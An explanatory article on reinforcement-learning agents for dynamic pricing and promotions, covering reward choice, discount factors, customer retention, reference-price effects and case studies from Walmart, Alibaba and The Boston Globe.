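# Reinforcement learning for pricing and promotion: the side effects of maximising profit, and how to control them

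## How a pricing agent works and what its reward leaves out

Dynamic pricing means changing a price over time as demand, stock or rivals' prices change. Airlines pioneered it, and hotels, ride-hailing companies, landlords and online shops now use it too. A promotion is a temporary cut from the usual price, such as a coupon or an end-of-season markdown. For the seller, choosing a discount is much the same decision as choosing a price. In *Algorithmic Pricing*, Spann, Bertini and colleagues (2024) exclude a bar's pre-announced happy hour from dynamic pricing, because no change in demand triggers it. They use a wider term, algorithmic pricing, for any use of programs to set prices automatically, including personalised pricing, in which the seller sets a price or discount for a person or group from data about them.

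A pricing agent is software that repeatedly chooses prices or discounts and adjusts its choices based on the results. The most obvious reason to use one is that the largest retailers sell too many products for people to review every price. *Thompson Sampling for Dynamic Pricing* (Ganti, Sustik and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Walmart's research group, puts the stock of the biggest physical stores at about 100,000 items and the catalogues of the largest online retailers at more than 400 million.

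Speed is another reason. Spann and colleagues describe a company with 225 gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums that changed its prices only twice a year, largely because of the labour needed to print new tags and decide on new prices. Electronic shelf labels reduce that labour. Some stock is also perishable, such as a hotel room, which cannot be sold once the night has passed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that roughly seventy per cent of reservations at one Chinese budget hotel chain arrived within three days of the stay, which leaves a manager little time to think about each night's rates.

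Buyers can also gain from flexible prices. Higher fares when cars are scarce bring out more drivers and leave the cars to the riders who need them most. Hotels fill empty rooms by lowering their prices. Spann and colleagues cite an estimate that UberX, Uber's standard service, gave riders in the United States $6.8 billion more in value than they paid in 2015. That estimate covers the whole service, so flexible fares can account for only part of the gain.

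### The learning loop

Suppose a shop sells one product, which costs it $10 a unit. At a price of p dollars it sells 100 − 2p units a day, so it sells 50 units at $25 and 40 at $30. The software has only the record of what sold at the prices the shop has charged so far, not the formula, and it works in a cycle.

1. It reads the state, meaning the facts on which it will base its choice. These might be the day of the week, the stock left and last week's sales.
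2. It takes an action: it sets a price or a discount.
3. Customers buy or walk away, and the software records the reward, the one number that its training is meant to make as large as possible. If the reward is daily profit, a price of $25 brings (25 − 10) × 50 = $750.
4. It adjusts its policy, the rule that links each state to an action, in favour of whatever has brought more reward. The next day starts from a new state, which yesterday's price may have helped to shape.

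*AIGP* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system with the same parts, which sets discounts on Tao Factory, part of the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba. The system's state includes product attributes, sales, stock, clicks and whether a promotion is running. Its action is the change in the discount since the day before, which lets one policy serve products whose usual discounts differ widely.

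Most such systems add up reward over many days, and the discount factor (nothing to do with price discounts) fixes how much the later days count. Call it γ, a number between 0 and 1. The agent then maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is today's reward, r₁ tomorrow's, and so on. With γ at 0.99 per day, a dollar of profit in a hundred days counts for 37 cents, and a dollar in a year for less than 3. With γ at 0.5, the value that Rawat reports for a system that ranks new products on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, a dollar a week away counts for less than one cent. So a customer who leaves next spring barely registers, even when the reward does include the profit she would have brought.

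Finally, the agent has to explore, because the shop cannot learn that $30 earns more than $25 without at some point charging $30 or a price near it. Rothschild showed in 1974, as Rawat recounts, that a seller who always charges the best-looking price so far can stay at the wrong one forever, because charging it yields no information about the others. But exploring on real customers costs money. If the seller starts knowing nothing about demand, in the worst case even the best method loses revenue roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of customers. After 10,000 customers, the loss is something like the revenue from 100 customers, though this is an order-of-magnitude estimate and not a forecast for any particular shop.

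### Bandits, full reinforcement learning, and forecasts with an optimiser

The simplest learning design is the bandit, named after the slot machine. Each price is like a machine with an unknown payout, and the software must find the best one while losing as little money as possible trying the others. A bandit can take account of the weekday or the weather, but it assumes that today's price has no effect on tomorrow's customers.

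Full reinforcement learning drops that assumption. A price can change the state that follows, by running down the stock or by leading customers to wait for the next sale. Rawat argues that the added complexity makes sense only when present actions alter later states and some of the reward arrives late. Facebook's Horizon, a platform for putting such systems into production, checks for this by first fitting a model of what happens next. If nothing in the state helps to predict the next state, the problem isn't sequential, and ordinary prediction will do. If no part of the state both responds to the action and predicts the reward, a bandit is enough. Facebook used these checks for notifications, but a pricing team could run them on its stock levels and past discounts.

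A bandit scored on today's profit cannot account for harm that arrives next month, however much data it collects, because it does not model how today's price affects next month's sales. The seller would have to include an estimate of that harm in the reward.

The commoner design is neither of these. Ganti and colleagues set out the version Walmart was running in 2018. One model forecasts how many units of each item would sell at yesterday's price. A second estimates the item's price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity sold for a one per cent change in price. An optimiser then combines the two and searches for the prices that bring the most revenue from a basket of items, within limits on margins, on the price itself and on how far it may move in a day. The shop applies the prices, and the next day the cycle starts again. Near yesterday's price the combined model is a straight line:

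expected sales ≈ f + f × e × (p − p₀) / p₀

with p₀ for yesterday's price, f for the forecast at that price and e for the elasticity. In the example shop at $25, f is 50. A one per cent rise is 25 cents and loses half a unit, which is one per cent of 50, so e is −1. Put those in and the line comes out as 100 − 2p, the true demand. At $30 the elasticity is −1.5, so a single figure for "the" elasticity of a product holds only around the price at which someone measured it.

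Elasticity is also the weak part of the design. Ganti and colleagues found it much harder to estimate elasticity than to forecast demand, because many items had sold at fewer than five different prices in the previous few months. A system that never experiments does little to fix this. They therefore used Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible elasticities for each item, draws one at random, charges the best price for that draw, and uses the result to narrow the range. Prices vary more for items with uncertain elasticities, where there is most to learn. The forecast and the optimiser stay in place, so the system is now a bandit with a demand model inside it, and the designs overlap.

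*Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) analyses a version of the estimate-then-optimise cycle in which sellers try prices around their current one, fit a straight line to the latest batch of sales, and move part of the way towards the price that the line implies is best for immediate revenue.

### What companies are known to use

There is little public evidence on this, and the least is on full reinforcement learning. The adoption counts that Spann and colleagues collect are old. A 2016 study found that about a third of Amazon sellers of best-selling products were probably using pricing algorithms, but could not establish which ones. Another found rent-setting software in at least a quarter of the buildings in its data as of 2019. Neither count separates software that learns from software that follows a fixed rule, so they don't show how common any of the three designs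 is in 2025 or 2026.

Combining a forecast with an optimiser is very likely the most common of these approaches. Ganti and colleagues called it the typical approach in 2018. Kevin Bright, a former head of pricing for Europe at the consultancy McKinsey, told Spann and colleagues that most pricing models are simpler than they could be because decision-makers need to recognise the variables in them. His claim is based on his own experience rather than a survey.

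The Walmart work is the clearest public case of bandits used for pricing. Rawat reports that in a five-week test on roughly 5,000 items, Thompson sampling produced a statistically significant increase in revenue per item over the system that did not experiment. The test does not show what Walmart runs today.

Rawat's survey of field deployments has two cases of full reinforcement learning in pricing: experiments on Alibaba's Tmall that began in 2018, and the Chinese hotel chain, which tried its system in five hotels in 2015 and then adopted it. The hotel system set only one number, the average discount, so that managers could follow it. Taobao's ranking system doesn't count as a third case because, although it nominally had a price-like action, only its ranking score took effect on the live site.

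Alibaba's AIGP is newer than all of these. Ma and colleagues report that in live tests over 14 days it beat the existing system by 13.21 per cent on the total value of goods sold and by 7.59 per cent on return on investment. A large language model picks the discount, and reinforcement learning influences that choice indirectly. It is used to train a value estimator on more than five million records from six months of past pricing. The estimator scores candidate discounts so that the developers can tune the language model towards the better ones. The training required no experiments on customers, which the team considered too risky for the business. The reported gains come from the company's own staff and are large compared with the usual gain of reinforcement learning over an established production system, which Rawat puts at about one or two per cent across all fields.

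### Side effects, and how they differ from errors

The table shows what happens at four prices in the earlier shop example. Buyers' gain is the most each buyer would have paid minus what they did pay, added up over everyone who bought.

| Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 50 | $1,250 | $750 | $625 |
| $28 | 44 | $1,232 | $792 | $484 |
| $30 | 40 | $1,200 | $800 | $400 |
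| $35 | 30 | $1,050 | $750 | $225 |

Profit at price p is (p − 10)(100 − 2p), which peaks at $30. An agent that raises the price from $25 to $30 therefore maximises profit, but the shop sells a fifth fewer units. Forty buyers pay $5 more each and ten go without, so buyers lose $225 while the seller gains $50. The reward includes only the seller's profit, so the buyers' loss does not affect it.

Profit is the same at $25 and at $35, so a profit reward scores the two prices equally, even though the shop sells 20 more units at $25. At $28 the shop would make one per cent less profit than at $30, the most profitable price, but sell ten per cent more units. An agent rewarded for revenue would have kept the price at $25.

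A side effect is any consequence of the agent's prices that its reward leaves out, and it can be good or bad. For example, if the shop had started at $35, the same agent would have cut the price to $30, sold ten more units and left buyers $175 better off. The harmful side effects fall into four kinds.

The table shows one side effect, lost volume. It matters most to a company trying to win market share, for which the profit-maximising price may be wrong.

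Damage to customer relationships takes longer to appear. According to research that Spann and colleagues review, people tend to accept a price rise that covers higher costs and to resent one that merely follows demand. Mark Billige, chief executive of the pricing consultancy Simon-Kucher, told them that customers complain about paying more than somebody else, or more than the day before, but rarely about the level of the price itself.

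Unfair differences between customers can arise when the agent has data about who is buying. Removing gender from the data is not enough, because software can pick up the same pattern from other variables. Alibaba's AIGP leaves out individual profiles and prices the product, so it cannot tailor a price to a person.

If several sellers use pricing software, competition between them may weaken, and their prices may settle above the level that independent, competing sellers would reach. Each agent would then record high profit. The executives Spann and colleagues interviewed expected price wars instead, so even the direction of this effect is in dispute.

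All four differ from plain errors, in which the agent fails even at maximising profit. Suppose the software has data on too few past prices and estimates demand as 75 − p. That fits the 50 units sold at $25, but it assumes that sales fall only half as fast as they really do when the price rises. The shop therefore charges $42.50, sells 15 units and makes $487.50, down from $750. The drop will show up in the profit report, and better data will correct the estimate. Better data will not prevent the loss of a fifth of sales at $30, because that price does maximise profit and the agent would only reach it sooner.

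Whether an outcome is a side effect or an error depends on the reward. Suppose a customer leaves for good because of a price rise. If the reward is this week's profit, losing her is a side effect. If the reward is the profit expected from her over the whole relationship, losing her can be an error, and the agent has at least some chance of learning to avoid it.

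## Choosing the objective: profit now, sales volume and customers who return

Someone has to choose a pricing agent's reward before training it. The usual candidates are revenue, profit, revenue or profit per visitor, profit with a volume target, and customer lifetime value (the expected profit from a customer over the whole relationship, with later profit discounted). These rewards differ largely in how much credit they give the agent for one more sale.

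### What one more sale is worth

In the example shop, which sells 100 − 2p units a day at a price of p dollars and pays $10 for each, a sale brings p − 10 dollars of profit today. Suppose it is also worth b dollars in some way that today's profit leaves out, perhaps because some buyers come back. The seller should then maximise

(p − 10 + b)(100 − 2p)

and the best price works out at 30 − b/2 dollars.

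A plain profit reward sets b at zero, so the agent charges $30. The case for it is that profit includes costs, the owners care about it and the accounts already measure it. Researchers often use it. For example, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (2026) rewards each simulated seller for revenue minus cost.

An agent rewarded for revenue charges $25, which is the best price when b is $10. It behaves as if every sale brought in an extra $10, which cancels the unit's $10 cost. If the unit cost were $30, the agent would still charge $25 and lose $5 on every sale. Revenue is a reasonable reward when one more sale costs almost nothing. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) chose discounts for digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe* to maximise revenue, because serving another online reader costs very little compared with the subscription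 price.

With a volume target, the agent maximises profit but has to sell at least a given number of units. If the shop's target is 44 units a day, the agent charges $28 and gives up $8 of daily profit. It would choose the same price with b at $4, and selling one more unit would then reduce profit by about $4. Whoever set the target has therefore valued an extra sale at $4, probably without knowing it. Raising the target to 50 units raises that value to $10. A manager can check a target by asking whether another buyer is really worth that much later.

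*Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing* (2020) argues that a purchase can change what the customer does next, such as whether she buys again or stays loyal, and that this can justify preferring more buyers to more revenue now. The effect differs between customers, so using a single b for all of them is crude.

A team can impose a volume target as a hard limit on the agent or include sales volume in the reward. Facebook's Horizon platform makes the reward easy to change. Rawat says that Horizon stores the business measures separately and combines them into a reward only at training time, using weights that the team supplies. A pricing team could do the same with profit and units sold, and retrain with a larger weight on units without collecting new records. The target can also be a customer retention rate. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer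 Credit* (2022) mentions a 2019 project that priced insurance renewals to maximise revenue while keeping the renewal rate above a minimum, though only on synthetic data.

Ma and colleagues reward AIGP, Alibaba's discount-setting system on Tao Factory, for each day's progress towards a sales threshold for a product's first 14 days, and for the return on investment. They measure both against the average for products in the same category that reached the threshold, so that the agent isn't rewarded just because a product is popular. The sales target suits new products because early sales affect how prominently the site's search and recommendations show them later.

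The paper calls this long-term value, but its discount factor of 0.95 a day puts most of the weight on the next few weeks. A reward two weeks away counts for about half as much as today's, and one a month away for about a fifth.

### The Tmall experiment

The number of people who view a product online can also vary so much from day to day that it hides any effect of price on revenue. The obvious solution is to use revenue divided by the number of visitors as the reward. *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-documented trial of this reward, in which an agent set real prices on Alibaba's Tmall from July 2018.

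The agent priced each product separately. Its state had four groups of facts:

- the price customers actually paid, with discounts and coupons;
- recent sales and revenue;
- page views, unique visitors and buyers;
- customer comments and the position of similar products.

The agent chose a price between the lowest and the highest that the product had carried over some past period. The team tried two methods. A deep Q-network divides that range into steps, estimates the discounted reward that would follow from each one, and picks the step with the highest estimate. Deep deterministic policy gradient outputs an exact price. Both changed prices at most once a day. More frequent changes would have let the agent react sooner, but the team worried that they would damage the product's "price image" and customers' trust, and chose the daily limit after talking to pricing managers.

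The team used revenue per unique visitor as the reward, or profit per unique visitor where it knew the cost. This worked for luxury goods, where price and revenue per visitor were negatively correlated (−0.57) over 90 days. For fast-moving goods, the cheap items that people buy often, the correlation was 0.15, and the team could not rely on training to converge. It therefore rewarded the change in revenue per visitor since an earlier day instead.

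That sounds like a different objective, but in theory it is nearly the same one. Write x₀ for today's revenue per visitor, x₁ for tomorrow's, and x₋₁ for yesterday's. If the agent compares each day with the one before, the discounted sum of its rewards over an unlimited future is

(x₀ − x₋₁) + γ(x₁ − x₀) + γ²(x₂ − x₁) + … = (1 − γ)(x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + …) − x₋₁

Yesterday's figure is fixed, so a policy that maximises the left side also maximises discounted revenue per visitor. This algebra is not in the paper, but it suggests that the new reward made learning steadier without changing the goal.

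The team had no simulator of the market, and an untrained agent would have started by setting bad prices on real stock. They therefore pre-trained it on records of earlier prices set by pricing managers or older rules, and of the results.

The team then ran an offline test on more than 40,000 fast-moving products, using 60 days of sales, or about 2.4 million records. They trained the agent on the first 59 days and scored it on the last. The score was the average recorded reward on that day, counting only records where the price charged was close to the one the agent would have chosen. Agents rewarded for the change scored higher and more steadily than agents rewarded for the level, and agents that set exact prices eventually scored higher than agents that used steps.

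This test was a simple way to reject bad versions before they reached customers, but a good score is only weak evidence that a version is good. The score covers only the products on which the agent and the old pricing agreed, which may have been the easy ones. Because the test uses one day's sales, it also misses anything customers do the following week.

The first live trial covered a markdown season. The agent set discounts in steps of ten percentage points on 500 luxury products, mainly handbags and clothes, with about ten pieces of each in stock. Its reward was profit per visitor. For comparison, managers priced 2,000 products from the same brands and categories with similar sales patterns. Liu and colleagues write that they compared products this way because the law did not let them show different customers different prices at the same time. Both groups of products kept their everyday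 prices for the first 15 days, and then the markdowns began.

| Average per visitor | Agent, 500 products | Managers, 2,000 products |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, days 1–15 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Revenue, days 16–30 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Profit, days 1–15 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Profit, days 16–30 | 0.16 | −0.04 |

The figures are not in yuan. The team rescaled revenue and profit separately, so figures can be compared across a row, but revenue can't be compared with profit. During the markdowns, the agent's products earned well over a third more revenue per visitor. The managers had cut prices below cost and lost money. On day 26 the agent also priced at a loss, and both measures then rose for the rest of the season. Liu and colleagues interpret the loss as a sacrifice that led to the later gains. They may be right, and a discount factor of 0.99 a day should allow such a trade-off, but it happened only once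 and could be luck.

The second trial compared 1,000 fast-moving products from 200 categories, priced by the agent, with 3,000 matched products priced by managers. Over 30 days the agent scored 5.10 on the team's index and the managers scored 1.00. For another 30 days the team split the agent's products at random between the version of the software with exact prices, which scored 6.07, and the version with steps, which scored 5.03. The managers again scored 1.00.

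A score of 5.10 means that the increase in revenue per visitor was 5.1 times the increase for the managers' products, not that revenue was five times as high. The index is revenue per visitor on a given day minus the figure for the same product a year earlier, which removes most seasonal effects. The team then rescaled the results so that the managers' average increase became 1.00.

If revenue per visitor rose from 2.00 to 2.02 yuan for the managers' products, it would have risen from 2.00 to about 2.10 yuan for the agent's. That is five times the growth, but only about four per cent more revenue per visitor. The paper gives the index but not the unscaled growth, so the real advantage could be much smaller or larger than this.

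The groups were well matched. When both had the same pricing policy, they scored 1.00 and 0.99 over 30 days. But the managers were a weaker benchmark than they might seem, because they had too many products to watch. They usually set prices at the start of the month and later changed some of those for products that sold below expectations. The agent could change every price daily. Part of its lead may come simply from adjusting prices more often, and a simple daily rule might have captured some of it. Only the trial of the two kinds of software compares methods that both set prices daily.

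### What dividing by visitors hides

A reward per visitor has a gap that follows from its formula. Liu and colleagues don't report that it caused harm on Tmall.

Suppose the example shop gets 200 visitors a day and charges $30. Forty of them buy, so revenue is $1,200, or $6 per visitor. Then 50 people decide the shop has become too expensive and stop coming. If ten of them would have bought, the shop now sells 30 units and revenue falls to $900. With 150 visitors, that is still $6 per visitor, so the reward is unchanged. If only five of them would have bought, revenue is $1,050, or $7 per visitor, so the reward rises by a sixth even though revenue has fallen by an eighth.

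The Tmall agent's state included the number of visitors, but the agent lost no reward when traffic fell. A longer horizon would not help, because future rewards use the same formula.

The Tmall index used for evaluation also divides by visitors, so it could not have revealed a loss of customers either. Anyone using a per-visitor reward should at least report total visitors, revenue and profit next to it. A stronger fix is to divide by a number that the agent's prices cannot change, such as the number of customers who were active before the trial began, and to count anyone who has since left as zero. The reward then falls when people leave, while passing traffic on a busy day still doesn't increase the divisor.

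This problem is smaller for products sold to one-off buyers. A shopper who buys one discounted handbag might never have returned anyway, in which case profit per visitor over a short markdown season is a fair measure of what the seller wants. For snacks and household goods, which people buy regularly, it leaves out much more of what the seller wants.

### Counting customers who return

Such losses can be large and build up slowly. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) describes a field experiment by Anderson and Simester (2010) with customers who had recently paid more for an item that the seller then discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8 per cent fewer orders over the next 28 months, and the effect was largest among the firm's most valuable customers.

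Consider a customer who places one order a month for as long as she stays. At the lower of two prices the seller earns $5 on each order, and 92 per cent of customers stay from one month to the next. At the higher price the seller earns $6, and 88 per cent stay. With a margin of m, a monthly retention rate of s and a monthly discount factor of γ, the customer's lifetime value is

m + mγs + m(γs)² + … = m / (1 − γs)

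At a discount factor of 0.99, the lower price gives 5 / (1 − 0.9108), or about $56 per customer. The higher price gives 6 / (1 − 0.8712), or about $47, so the seller makes about $9 less per customer despite earning an extra dollar on each order.

The two prices give the same discounted return when the discount factor is about 0.89. At lower factors, the agent picks the price with the $6 margin.

| Discount factor per month | Same factor per day | $5 margin, 92% stay | $6 margin, 88% stay |
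|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9997 | $56.1 | $46.6 |
| 0.89 | 0.996 | $27.6 | $27.7 |
| 0.74 | 0.99 | $15.7 | $17.2 |
| 0.21 | 0.95 | $6.2 | $7.4 |

A discount factor of 0.99 is easy to misjudge because its effect depends on the unit of time. The Tmall agents used 0.99 per day, which is only 0.74 per month. With that setting, an agent would choose the worse price even if its reward counted every departing customer correctly. AIGP's 0.95 per day is about 0.21 per month. These weren't mistakes, because neither team was trying to value customers over years. But a team that copied either number into an agent meant to protect retention would make it sacrifice retention for immediate profit. A factor of 0.99 per month already implies a cost of money of about 13 per cent a year, and few companies have a financial reason to go much lower.

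Lifetime value fits reinforcement learning well. *Autonomous CRM Control via CLV Approximation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) points out that when the reward is money from a customer, the value a Q-network learns is the customer's lifetime value from that point on, given the action taken now. *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which trained neural networks to choose marketing actions for lifetime value, traces this use of reinforcement learning to work by Pednault and colleagues in 2002.

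The agent needs a discount factor high enough to give weight to the future, and a reward that falls when customers leave. Total profit eventually falls when they do, but profit per visitor may not.

The third requirement is that the state include information about customers, such as how many are still active and what they paid before. A Q-network estimates future profit from the next state. If that state holds only the weekday, stock and current price, two shops that match on all three get the same estimate, even if one has just driven away a tenth of its customers. The loss reduces later profit, but the agent cannot connect it to the price that caused it and treats it as random variation. If the state includes the number of active customers, a price that drives people away leads to a measurably worse next state, and the agent can learn to avoid that price.

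Xie's theoretical model includes a variable that measures how strained the relationship between seller and buyer has become. An offer above what the buyer considers acceptable increases the strain, even if she rejects it, and the strain fades over time. The pricing agent maximises today's profit plus the discounted value of the relationship after the offer. A real seller would need a proxy for the strain, such as the time since each customer's last order or the gap between today's price and the reference price (the price customers have come to expect).

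Protecting privacy makes it harder to optimise for customers who return, because an agent that works without individual profiles, as AIGP does, has no record of who comes back. Counts for each product, such as the number of repeat buyers last month, would supply some of that information without letting the agent set prices for individual customers.

The opposite omission, a good state with no horizon, also costs money. *Pricing Today, Shaping Tomorrow* (Zou, Li and Zheng, 2026) models a service in which each order can lengthen the wait for the next customer. It compares two pricing rules. The first accounts for how the current backlog deters today's buyer, but it maximises only current revenue and so ignores the wait that today's sale creates. The second also estimates how a purchase changes future revenue. That estimate plays the same part as b in the example shop, and here it can be negative,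 because a sale today may put off better customers tomorrow. Across 200 simulated runs, the second rule's shortfall against a perfectly informed seller was 41 per cent smaller. Zou, Li and Zheng designed both the market and the winning method, so the size of the gap won't carry over to a real seller.

Rewarding the retention rate itself is simpler than rewarding lifetime value, but it can lead an agent to offer discounts that lose revenue. *Simulation-Based Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalized Retail Promotions* (2024) gave the same coupon to all 100 simulated customers over 70 rounds. Retention kept rising as the coupon grew to 50 per cent, but revenue fell over most of that range, and the policy with no coupon earned the most. An agent rewarded for retention would have chosen a coupon that reduced revenue. Lifetime value balances retention against revenue, provided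 that its estimates are right.

### The errors in a lifetime-value estimate

The retention estimates may be wrong. In the example, the true retention rate at the higher price is 88 per cent. If the seller estimates it at 90.5 per cent, the $6 margin appears to be worth about $58, more than the $56 of the better option, and the error of two and a half points reverses the decision. Watching 1,000 customers for a month measures a rate like this only to within about two points either way, so an error of that size is quite likely in a small test.

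Longer horizons make this worse, because most of the value lies in months that nobody has observed yet. Yang and colleagues explain that lifetime-value models typically assume a mathematical form for how customers drop away and extend it into the future. If that form is wrong, the estimated value will be wrong too. They add that such a model takes substantial work to build outside the simplest subscription businesses. When a shopper stops coming back, there is no cancellation date as there is for a subscriber, so the shop has to guess when she left.

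The agent needs to estimate how a price changes a customer's chance of leaving. Even an accurate prediction of who will leave can be a bad guide to pricing, because some customers who are likely to leave will go whatever the seller offers, and some loyal ones would have stayed without a discount. Yang and colleagues cite a telecoms experiment in which contacting customers before they had thought of leaving increased departures, apparently because it prompted them to reconsider their plans.

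Their own remedy combines an experiment with old records, and works in four steps.

1. In historical data, where later revenue is known, they learn how a subscriber's payments and reading over six months predict her long-term revenue.
2. They offer discounts at random to current subscribers.
3. After six months they use the historical relationship to predict each subscriber's long-term revenue.
4. They choose the rule for handing out discounts that has the highest predicted total.

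The first experiment covered about 45,000 *Boston Globe* subscribers, some of whom had their price cut from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. Once the actual long-term revenue was known, a rule learned from it did not perform measurably better than the rule learned from six months of data. Rules that directly targeted short-term measures did worse. A second experiment, with about 95,000 subscribers, tested six offers, including a gift card and a thank-you email. The team estimates that the approach added $4–5 million in revenue over three years.

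This is the strongest evidence here that a seller can aim at long-term value without waiting years for it. The method depends on the discount's effect showing in readers' behaviour within the six months, and on that behaviour still predicting long-term value as it did in the past. A discount that taught readers to wait for the next one might make those predictions wrong.

Six months is also far too slow for an agent that changes prices every day. But the seller can run an occasional experiment to estimate b, the later profit from one more sale, and add that estimate to the agent's daily reward. The estimate need not be very accurate. Suppose the true b in the example shop is $4, so that the best price is $28 and a day's sales are worth $968, including later profit. Ignoring b leads to a price of $30 and lowers that total to $960, and so does an estimate of $8, which leads to a price of $26.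 With this demand curve, any estimate between zero and twice the true value does better than leaving b out.

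## Planning discounts: how promotions change what customers do later

The later profit from an extra sale depends partly on how the seller won it. A customer who bought at half price may come back because she liked the product, hold off because half price now seems normal, or want something different next time. In *Dynamic Coupon Targeting Using Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao Liu draws these three effects from earlier research on promotions and describes the sequence of discounts that suits each one.

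A deep discount lowers the customer's reference price. The usual price then feels like a loss, and next time the seller needs a deeper discount to get the same response. A seller facing this effect should start with small discounts and increase them gradually.

Inertia, or loyalty, calls for the opposite. Someone who has bought once is more likely to buy again, because she knows the product or because switching takes effort. The seller should therefore discount deeply at first to bring in as many buyers as possible, then reduce the discounts.

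Variety-seeking buyers tire of a product and try another. With such buyers, a deep discount adds sales today but reduces later sales of the same product, so the advice is to keep the discount small and constant.

A seller can't follow all this advice at once, so it has to find out how its own customers behave. Liu could do this because Taobao Live, Alibaba's livestream shopping service, had been handing out coupons at random. Hosts present products on their channels, and a coupon pops up shortly after a viewer enters one. Liu compared viewers who first got a low discount with viewers who first got a high one, where both groups got a medium discount on their next visit to a channel.

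| Share of viewers who used the coupon | Low discount first | High discount first |
|---|---|---|
| First visit | 5.21% | 11.30% |
| Next visit, medium discount for everyone | 9.82% | 7.85% |

The same medium coupon worked less well on people who had just seen a better one, as the reference-price effect predicts. Suppose 100 viewers consider a ¥100 item and the three discounts are 20, 35 and 60 per cent, roughly the middle of each of Liu's bands. Starting with the 60 per cent coupon brings in more revenue on the first visit than starting with the 20 per cent coupon (¥452 against ¥417), but less over both visits (¥962 against ¥1,055).

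Liu found no sign of inertia or variety-seeking. Among viewers who got a high discount twice in a row, 11.30 per cent of those who bought the first time also bought the second time, compared with 11.21 per cent of those who did not buy the first time. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. The test covers purchases anywhere on the platform, so a single host or brand might still have loyal buyers. Liu suspects that clothing and cosmetics, which dominate livestream shopping, attract little loyalty. The result could easily be different for other products, such as printer ink.

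### A discount that wins the month and loses the year

Suppose the example shop's customers have a reference price of r dollars. Every dollar that the price p falls below it adds two sales a day to the usual 100 − 2p, and every dollar above it removes two:

units sold = 100 − 2p + 2(r − p)

While customers expect to pay $30 and the shop charges $30, their reference price stays the same and the shop earns $800 a day. Suppose the reference price moves halfway towards the shop's price each month. The shop cuts its price to $25 for one month, then returns to $30.

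| Month | Price | Reference price | Units a day | Profit a day | Total gain or loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | $30.00 | 60 | $900 | +$3,000 |
| 2 | $30 | $27.50 | 35 | $700 | $0 |
| 3 | $30 | $28.75 | 37.5 | $750 | −$1,500 |
| 4 | $30 | $29.38 | 38.75 | $775 | −$2,250 |
| 12 | $30 | $30.00 | 40 | $800 | −$3,000 |

The last column compares the shop with one that charged $30 all year, counting 30 days to a month. The discount earns an extra $3,000 in its first month and then costs $6,000. In this model, customers with longer memories adjust their expectations more slowly, so the loss takes longer to appear but eventually reaches the same size.

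An agent that maximises each month's profit does worse than this, because it never goes back to $30. Once the reference price has dropped, the most profitable price is $24.38 in the second month and $23.98 in the third, and it eventually settles at about $23.33. At that price the shop earns $711 a day instead of $800. The agent's total profit stays ahead of the $30 shop's for five months, so the agent would look successful in a one-quarter trial, but by the end of the year it is 6 per cent behind.

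Buyers benefit because they pay less and buy a third more units than at $30, so the harm falls on the seller. That harm is a side effect rather than an error, since $24.38 is the best price for month two if later months are ignored.

### The Alibaba shopping-cart experiment

*The Long-term and Spillover Effects of Price Promotions on Retailing Platforms*, by Dennis Zhang, Hengchen Dai, Lingxiu Dong and colleagues at Alibaba, describes the largest experiment on the later effects of discounts. The experiment covered more than 100 million customers and 11,000 retailers. According to *Olin study* (Greenbaum, 2019), a news article from Zhang's university, it ran from 12 March to 11 April 2016, and customers were eligible if they had left a product untouched in the shopping cart for over 24 hours. Alibaba offered a random selection of these customers a discount on that product and offered the others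 nothing.

Sales of the discounted products doubled on the day. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Online Coupons Work in the Moment*, which draws on the 2018 working paper, the median discount was 13 per cent, the offer lasted a few hours, and customers who received it were 116 per cent more likely to buy. Among the two-thirds who saw the offer, the increase was 173 per cent.

The researchers then followed both groups for another month. The effect sizes below also come from UCLA Anderson Review's account of the working paper. It describes one million users rather than 100 million, perhaps because the analysis used a sample.

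| In the month after the experiment | Customers who had received coupons, compared with those who had not |
|---|---|
| Products viewed | 0.53% more |
| Share of products put in the cart | 0.41% higher |
| Price paid for the same items | 0.02% lower |

Customers who had received coupons were also more likely to buy something on the platform that month, which is evidence that the discounts did not just bring later purchases forward.

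Zhang told Greenbaum that the coupons were "training the customers to be more strategic". The direction of the results supports this, since people put more products in the cart, possibly hoping for another coupon, and paid slightly less. But the price effect is tiny, at ¥2 per ¥10,000 of later spending.

However, Alibaba's experiment offered coupons for only one month. Customers could learn to get a coupon by putting the product in their cart and waiting a day. A permanent programme would give them many more chances to learn this, and the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would then become.

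The changes in browsing and cart use also reached sellers who had never offered a discount, because customers who learn to look for bargains in one shop look for them in others too. A single seller has no reason to make its pricing agent account for the resulting losses, which fall on other sellers, but the platform does because it earns from all of them.

Greenbaum writes that the results persuaded Alibaba to "pull the plug" on cart promotions. UCLA Anderson Review, citing the researchers, gives a milder account in which Alibaba chose not to expand the programme aggressively, grew more cautious about other targeted promotions, and began to consider rewards other than money. The milder account is probably more accurate, since it comes from the working paper.

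Finding an incentive other than money may be hard. *Retargeting Using Advertising and Promotions* (2021) reports another experiment on people who had abandoned a shopping cart. Reminder ads had little effect compared with doing nothing, but discounts increased purchases. Only the better discount brought more people back to the website to search.

RetailWire's *How does dynamic pricing affect online purchasing behavior?* summarises the researchers' advice to retailers, which was to try surprising or deeper promotions. Surprise makes sense because customers cannot plan to wait for an offer that follows no rule. Deeper discounts are harder to defend where reference prices matter, as they clearly did on Taobao Live.

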